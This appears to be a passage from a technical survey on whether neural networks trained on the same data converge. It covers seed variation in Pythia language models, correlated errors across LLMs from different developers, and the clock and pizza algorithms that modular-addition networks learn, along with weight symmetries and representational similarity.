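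Betker worked at OpenAI when he wrote the short essay, which draws on his experience training many generative models and contains no measurements. His examples are image generators of different designs that produce the same pictures, which fits what Zhang and colleagues later found for diffusion models. Betker extends the conclusion to chatbots, and writes that a name such as ChatGPT or Claude really refers to a dataset.

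In principle, language models have a unique target, as denoisers do. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted next-token probabilities equal the true ones, so two perfect models of the same text would agree on every context the text can contain. Experiments are needed to determine how closely real models agree.

### Ten runs on the same text

The Pythia language models come in ten sizes, all trained on the Pile, a collection of English documents with about 300 billion tokens. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine new training runs to the existing one for each of the five smallest sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run had its own random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the text.

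Runs of the same size usually had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests. But two of the ten largest models had jumps in their loss during training and ended up less accurate than the other eight, so training on the same text did not guarantee even the same average performance.

Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on individual answers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

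On two science tests, κ peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then stayed at about 0.5 from step 10,000 until training ended at step 143,000. If models choose each of four options equally often, chance agreement is 25%, and a κ of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to 62.5% of questions. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that κ peaked early because all the models began by choosing the same wrong default answers.

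Loss is much more reproducible. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), researchers trained models with 300 million weights on 200 million tokens, five times for each source of randomness. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights did, and 0.0072 when only the order did. As in Summers and Dinneen's image networks, either source alone produced nearly as much variation as both together. Combining several runs into an ensemble also lowered the loss, which could not have happened if the runs had made identical predictions.

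### How far apart the predicted words are

In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the full next-token distributions of Pythia models, whereas a multiple-choice answer shows only the option a model ranks highest. For each model size, they trained five seeds and measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between runs, averaged over pairs of runs and a sample of 4,662 tokens of held-out text.

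The runs did not steadily become more alike:

- Until about step 16, every run gave all tokens nearly equal probability, and the divergence hardly changed.
- From step 16 to step 256, the runs learned how common each token is, and the divergence fell sharply.
- From step 256 to step 2,000, they began to use context, each in its own way, and the divergence rose sharply.
- After step 2,000, it slowly fell again, faster in larger models.

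The models' loss fell throughout, so for a time the runs grew less alike while they all improved, as Garnier-Brun and colleagues' denoisers did. The smallest models hardly became more alike again and ended about as far apart as they had been before training. That distance is fairly small, because untrained models all predict something close to a uniform distribution.

Fehlauer and colleagues note that the final phase began as the models got better at using patterns from earlier in the same text. They suggest that the circuits responsible, known as induction heads, may stabilise training, but the only evidence is that the two changes coincided. The doubling bound of Eaton and colleagues may also explain why larger models agree better.

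The runs agreed well on common tokens and on function words such as determiners, pronouns and prepositions. They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they ended further apart than they began. The divergence was 0.013 when the next token was the word ending "ptions", about 0.41 for "whether" and "founded", and 2.87 for the capitals "LEY". Divergence was also low for tokens that were very easy for the trained model to predict, but among harder tokens the degree of difficulty made little difference.

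Models look more alike on another measure, the log-probability they give to the actual word in a sentence. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained transformers and two other kinds of language model, Mamba and RWKV, with six seeds for each. For a given seed, all three architectures received the same text in the same order. From step 80 of 4,000 onwards, the log-probabilities, measured on tens of thousands of sentences, had a correlation of at least 0.93 across both seeds and architectures.

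Models with that correlation can still differ considerably. If log-probabilities vary from word to word with a standard deviation of 3 nats, two models with a correlation of 0.93 typically differ by 3 × √(2 × 0.07), or 1.1 nats, so one gives the word three times the probability that the other does. Much of the correlation also reflects simple regularities that any competent model would learn. Across a larger collection of models, Michaelov and colleagues explained up to 98% of the variation in log-probabilities from how common a word is, how often it follows the preceding few words, and how similar its meaning is to the context.

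### Seeds, sizes and developers on one scale

In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) measured many kinds of difference between models on one scale. They computed the log-probability that each model assigns to each of 10,000 passages from the Pile. Half the variance, across passages, of the difference between two models' log-probabilities approximates the divergence between the models. Dividing this by the average passage length gives a figure in bits per byte. For comparison, the entropy of the text is roughly 0.71 bits per byte.

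| Models compared | Median divergence (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| One Pythia run, 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.011 |
| Pythia with 410 million weights, different seeds | 0.12 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 0.48 |
| Random pairs of the same model type | 0.95 |
| Random pairs across all model types | 2.2 |

The figure for seeds excludes the two unstable runs. Changing the seed alters a model much less than fine-tuning usually does. Random pairs of models from different families are about 18 times as far apart as two models trained with different seeds. Those pairs can differ in data, size, architecture and later training, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap comes from data.

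The Pythia models of different sizes learned from the same text. The divergence was 1.7 between the models with 410 million and 6.9 billion weights, but only 0.21 between those with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion. Betker's condition that models have "enough weights" therefore matters a great deal.

Late in training, the weights kept drifting while the predictions changed little. According to the growth rates Kishino and colleagues measured, ten times as many steps increased the squared distance in weights about tenfold but the divergence in predictions only about 1.6-fold. Over thousands of steps, each run moves much less than its distance from runs with other seeds, so it seems to settle near its own solution. The shrinking step size at the end of training probably contributes to this.

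Betker's claim is much better supported for average performance. In *LLMs on the Line* (2025), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues plotted the loss of more than 6,000 model checkpoints on various tests against their loss on general text. Changing the pre-training data moved the curve substantially. Changing the architecture from a Llama transformer to Mamba hardly moved it, and changing the model size, context length or optimiser settings also had little effect. The choice of tokeniser usually had a minor effect, although some published models fell clearly off the curve for reasons the researchers could not confirm.

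Two models trained on the same data to the same loss should therefore have similar average losses on other tests. But the curve, like the straight lines that Miller and colleagues found, doesn't show whether two models at the same point on it fail on the same questions.

### Shared wrong answers

Models from different developers learn from overlapping collections of public text, but not from the same distribution. They also go through different post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often such models make the same mistakes. It counted only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two accurate models will agree on most questions by both being right.

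On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the models' wrong answers matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choices.

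Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often, but accuracy had a larger effect on the first leaderboard. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both get wrong, compared with 60% for two average models. Being from the same company adds only 2 percentage points.

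Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong options are usually more plausible than others. If two models that miss a question independently choose one wrong option 75% of the time and the others 15% and 10% of the time, they match with probability 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10², or 59.5%, almost exactly the observed rate. The models could have learned to prefer that option from shared text, or it could be one that would mislead anybody. A mistake in the answer key would also raise the match rate, since two models that both gave the true answer would be marked wrong together.

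The practical effect of shared errors depends on the task. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm uses a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviews the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview, whereas independent random rankings would exclude 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. But we should expect any sensible ranking to exclude some applicants, and if every firm ranked them perfectly for the same job, 75% would get no interview.

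Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, compared 50 models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. They found real similarity between models, but the models rarely all rejected the same person. Rewording the prompt produced some variety even in a single model's predictions.

### Two models with 80% accuracy

Whether two models agree too much depends on how much agreement we should expect. If each is right on 80% of questions and their errors are independent, both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%, so they are right or wrong together on 68% of questions.

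Now suppose that three-quarters of the questions are easy and both models always get them right. On the remaining quarter, each model has a 20% chance of being right, independently of the other. Each is still 80% accurate overall (75% + 5%). They match on every easy question and on 0.2² + 0.8², or 68%, of the hard ones, which makes 92% overall. Both are wrong on 16% of all questions, four times as many as before, although the models share only which questions they find hard.

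An observed figure of 85% would be above the first baseline and below the second. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, showed that this problem affects published results. They took data from the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used and reanalysed it with a statistical model from educational testing, which gives each language model an ability and each question a difficulty. When they allowed difficulty to vary across questions, the excess correlation between models shrank substantially, and for some pairs it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

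The analysis estimates each question's difficulty from the same models' answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, it will classify the affected questions as hard and find nothing unusual. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlations looked like noise, but they became visible as the team added models from other companies. Similarly, in a controlled test on predicting people's incomes, forty random forests, which are combinations of decision trees, seemed unrelated until the analysis included other kinds of model.

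Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. For two models, we can sort the questions into four types: both right, both wrong, only the first right, and only the second right. Within each type, both results are certain, so no correlation remains. With m models, we need at most 2^m types. We therefore cannot establish excess agreement from data on right and wrong answers without some assumption about what counts as difficulty.

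### Correlated forecasts

Three models from different developers also made correlated errors when predicting real events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all old models by late 2026, on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. Each model's error was its forecast probability minus the outcome, which was 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74 for the three pairs of models. Excluding questions whose answers had probably leaked into the training data raised the average correlation from 0.77 to 0.78.

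Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise", and contrasts these figures with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 reported for human forecasters. But the outcome is part of every forecaster's error, so an event that nobody could foresee pushes all the errors in the same direction. Suppose every event is a fair coin flip and each forecast is 50% plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 25 points. The shared outcome has a variance of 0.25 and the noise has a variance of 0.0625, so the errors have a correlation of 0.25/0.3125, or 0.80, even though the forecasts are independent of each other.

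The real events were more predictable than coin flips. The Metaculus community's forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.084, about half that of the models (0.161 to 0.183). If the community's error represents what was truly unpredictable, and the models' additional errors were independent, the correlation between the models' errors would be only about 0.5. The gap between that and the observed 0.77 would then reflect shared misjudgements, and all three models overestimated the chance of "yes" on average. However, the community could revise its forecasts as news arrived, while the models saw only the question and its background. The outcomes may therefore have been less predictable for the models, which would raise the expected correlation above 0.5.

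### Separating data from difficulty

Models from different developers lack the natural baseline that retrained networks have for judging shared errors, because nobody has a comparable population from which, for example, GPT-4o and Claude are both random draws. Two runs with independent seeds are independent draws from the same training procedure, so their errors on any given question are independent. With enough runs, as in Jordan's experiments, the share that fail on a question measures its difficulty for that procedure and data. Any errors the runs share beyond chance come from what they have in common, including flaws in the data.

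Agreement between developers' models is weak evidence about training on matched distributions. Spiro lists overlapping text, similar post-training and similar architectures as possible causes of the correlated forecasts, but cannot separate their effects. Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate models share more errors is consistent with good models converging on the same patterns in the data. It could also arise if the questions that accurate models still get wrong are misleading for all models.

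The seed studies hold the data fixed, and they contradict the strong form of Betker's claim at the sizes tested. Pythia models trained on the same text have similar average scores, apart from the unstable runs, but they answer many questions differently and assign different probabilities to rare words. Larger models agree more, so the claim could still be nearly true of much larger models, but the studies repeated runs only for models with up to 410 million weights.

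A more decisive experiment would be to pre-train several large models on each of two random halves of one text collection, then give some models from each half one kind of post-training and the rest another. Comparing agreement within and between the groups would show how much it depends on the seed, the sample of text and the post-training. The experiment would also measure each question's difficulty in a way that doesn't depend on which companies' models are on a leaderboard.

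## Modular addition networks that agree on every input

Addition modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible inputs, so a computer can check whether two networks give the same answer on every one, whereas nobody can test a language model on every text it might receive. Researchers have also examined the internals of modular addition networks to see whether they compute the answer in the same way.

### The clock algorithm

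Addition modulo 12 is clock arithmetic, so a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1. Addition modulo 113 uses a clock with hours from 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small one-layer transformers on 30% of the 113 × 113 pairs. The networks quickly fit the training pairs but did badly on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

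One of these networks adds two numbers, a and b, by adding angles on a circle. The numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle k times, where k is a whole number called the frequency, so each number's angle is w = 2πk/113 more than the last.

1. The network places a at the point (cos wa, sin wa) and b at (cos wb, sin wb).
2. It multiplies these coordinates to find the point for the sum, using the identities cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
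3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.
4. It adds up the scores from several frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

With one frequency, the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer 2.59. Removing these frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

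### The pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some reach perfect accuracy without the multiplication in step 2. In a transformer, that multiplication depends on attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight each part of the input gets. When they fixed the attention to weight every part equally, the network used a different method.

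1. It places a and b on a circle, as before.
2. It takes the midpoint of the two points, which is cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).
3. The angle in this formula is only half the angle of the sum, and a negative first factor puts the midpoint on the opposite side of the circle. ReLU units can correct both problems by computing absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.
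4. The score for each answer c is then approximately |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c).

On a 12-hour clock, the midpoints of 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 12 and 1 all lie on one line through the centre, which passes halfway between 12 and 1. Each sum has its own line, and the regions around these lines resemble slices of pizza.

The method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish their different sums. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but the scores for the pairs closest to opposite shrink to 2.7% of their full size. Using several frequencies solves the problem because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

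Zhong and colleagues tested how well each formula matched the scores of a network with fixed attention, using one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%. A clock network and a pizza network can therefore choose the same answer for every pair of numbers but give the answers different scores. They are functionally equivalent only if we count the chosen answer as the output, rather than the scores.

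### Which networks learn which algorithm

Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from zero (fixed) to one (fully learned). Among networks that placed numbers on circles, those with weak attention tended to learn the pizza algorithm and those with strong attention the clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention before the clock became more common, perhaps because extra width helps the ordinary layers more than it helps attention. Some networks may use both algorithms, on different circles.

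Many networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers placed numbers on clear circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for transformers with two to four layers. Other networks arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), however, describes circular structure as a robust regularity across many studies of modular addition. Part of the difference may come from Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion, which required a circularity score of at least 99.5%.

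### One scheme or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clock and pizza networks follow the same general strategy, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

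A prime such as 113 cannot be split up in this way, but each frequency still narrows down the answer. With frequency 14, two numbers that differ by 16 are only two steps apart on the circle, so their scores are almost equal. With frequency 52, they are 41 steps apart and easy to distinguish. Each frequency picks out a group of plausible answers, and only the right answer belongs to every group. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed this pattern.

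Under this explanation, the networks share a strategy but may implement it differently. McCracken and colleagues compare the strategy to a search algorithm that programmers can write with different data structures, and they accept that clock and pizza circuits may compute the same features very differently.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the pure clock algorithm does not occur in practice. They examined a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues, looking at the signals entering the first layer of ReLU units for one frequency. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the signals formed the disc of midpoints expected from the pizza algorithm. Units in hundreds of newly trained networks, with fixed and learned attention, also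 responded most strongly to similar pairs of numbers.

The reconciliation is incomplete, though. The differences between the two groups were small but statistically significant on the new measure, and much larger on one of Zhong and colleagues' original measures, which compares how the score depends on each of the two inputs. Some units in the networks with learned attention also contained a component like those multiplication produces. The networks seem to share a strategy and much of their first step, while attention still changes how they carry out the strategy. The theorem behind the argument assumes that units respond to sine waves, so it does not cover every arrangement that Zhong and colleagues found.

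### Different weights for the same function

Other differences between networks have no effect on any output. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (Shen, 2023) describes several, including the reordering of hidden units mentioned earlier and, in ReLU networks, doubling the weights and bias that feed into a unit while halving the weights that lead out of it.

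These symmetries create many duplicates. A layer of 512 units, the size that Nanda and colleagues used, can be ordered in about 10^1,166 ways. Shen uses this fact to tighten limits on the complexity of a class of networks, but removing the duplicates from a simple count of functions, N, barely lowers ln N. If the layer's 131,072 incoming and outgoing weights take 16 bits each, ln N falls by about 2,700 from about 1.45 million.

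Some networks have no symmetries other than reordering and rescaling neurons. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that their weights can often be recovered from the function alone, up to those symmetries. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) suggests that such networks become rarer with depth and more common as width and input dimension grow together. Both papers deal with functions of continuous inputs, which constrain the weights much more than a function defined on only 12,769 input pairs.

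Extra hidden units give networks more ways to compute the same function with different internal activity. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) compares networks' representations, meaning the activity of their hidden units, by which inputs produce similar activity. Suppose we add a unit that is ten times as active as the useful ones but has an outgoing weight of zero. The output stays the same on every input, but the new unit dominates the comparison because similarity depends on the square of a unit's activity. Theiss and colleagues used changes of this kind to build networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity.

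They also prove that, under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights that produce a function removes this freedom. Training often includes a penalty on large weights, which may be one reason real networks are more alike than they have to be.

### When close outputs force similar representations

Matching output probabilities can be enough to make two models' last hidden layers similar. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) consider models that represent an input x and each label y as lists of M numbers, f(x) and g(y). The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Most classifiers and language models have this form.

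1. For any label y and a fixed reference label y₀, log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).
2. If two models give identical probabilities, the left-hand side is the same for both, so the right-hand sides must match too.
3. With M suitably different labels, this gives M independent equations, which determine f(x) in one model as a fixed linear transformation of f(x) in the other.

The argument applies only when a network has more labels than dimensions. GPT-2 meets this condition, with about 50,000 tokens and a representation of around a thousand numbers. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied does not, because it has 113 answers and 128 dimensions. The theorem also requires the networks to assign equal probabilities, whereas clock and pizza networks agree only on which answer they choose.

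Two models can assign nearly equal probabilities and still have very different representations. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models that agree on the likely label but arrange the unlikely labels differently. As the models become more confident, this difference hardly affects the probabilities. In one series of such pairs, the Kullback-Leibler divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the correlation between representations stayed at about 0.001, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

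Something similar happened in ordinary training, where two ResNet-18 classifiers with two-dimensional representations had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 on CIFAR-10. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. However, only their losses were nearly equal, since the divergence between their outputs was about 1.1.

Nielsen and colleagues do get a guarantee from a stricter measure of distance, which compares log-probabilities and so counts unlikely labels too. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions and a dissimilarity of 1 means unrelated. Even with two dimensions, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.25, and the distance for the CIFAR-10 pair was about 1.55. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks had smaller distances and more similar representations.

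### The Platonic representation hypothesis

These theorems describe which representations are possible, but training may produce only some of them. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. Their evidence includes that vision and language models agree more about which items are similar as the models get larger.

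*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) challenges the hypothesis on technical grounds. According to the summary in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), some of the apparent alignment may come from chance correlations, which become more likely as representations get larger.

Canonical correlation, a common similarity measure that searches for the best-matching directions, can give wide networks a high score even when they have nothing in common. If two networks each described 1,000 images with 500 random numbers per image, their average squared correlation would be about 0.5. With 50 numbers per image, it would be about 0.05. A measure based on nearest neighbours is less vulnerable, because two random sets of ten neighbours among 1,000 images overlap by about 1% at any width. But *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026)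 notes that the reported link between performance and similarity is limited to the nearest-neighbour measure.

Even real alignment between models would not show what they are converging towards. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the claim that they reflect an underlying reality. Shared training data or similar training methods could also make representations alike.

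### Changing networks that give the same answers

Two networks that agree on every input can respond differently to the same change in their number representations. Zhong and colleagues reduced these representations in a clock network and a pizza network to the six dimensions with the most variation. The clock network still answered every pair correctly, but the pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%.

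In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analysed this problem in two-layer linear networks. Such networks can solve a task perfectly with almost any hidden representation, and in one example they arranged the hidden activity in the shape of an elephant. They proved that resistance to noise in the weights forces the representation to reflect the task, whereas neither low error on new inputs nor resistance to noise in the inputs does.

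The smallest possible case is a network with two weights that outputs w₂w₁x. It returns x when both weights are 1 and also when w₁ = 100 and w₂ = 0.01, so the two versions agree on every input. Adding 0.1 to w₂ changes the balanced version's output to 1.1x and the unbalanced version's to 11x.

Fine-tuning has a similar effect. In a small step of plain gradient descent, the change in the output is proportional to w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the balanced version and about 10,000 for the unbalanced one. The same new example therefore changes the unbalanced network's output about 5,000 times as much. Shen likewise notes that gradient training is sensitive to rescaling. Rescaling doesn't change the output of a finished network, but it can greatly change the effect of further training. Reordering the units doesn't alter that effect, because gradient descent applies the same rule to each unit.

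This problem may be more complicated in larger networks. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) suggest that networks often represent one concept in several pieces, each active in different contexts, and that these pieces can interfere with unrelated behaviour. If so, fine-tuning might correct one piece and leave the others unchanged, and two networks with identical outputs before fine-tuning could apply the same correction to different inputs.
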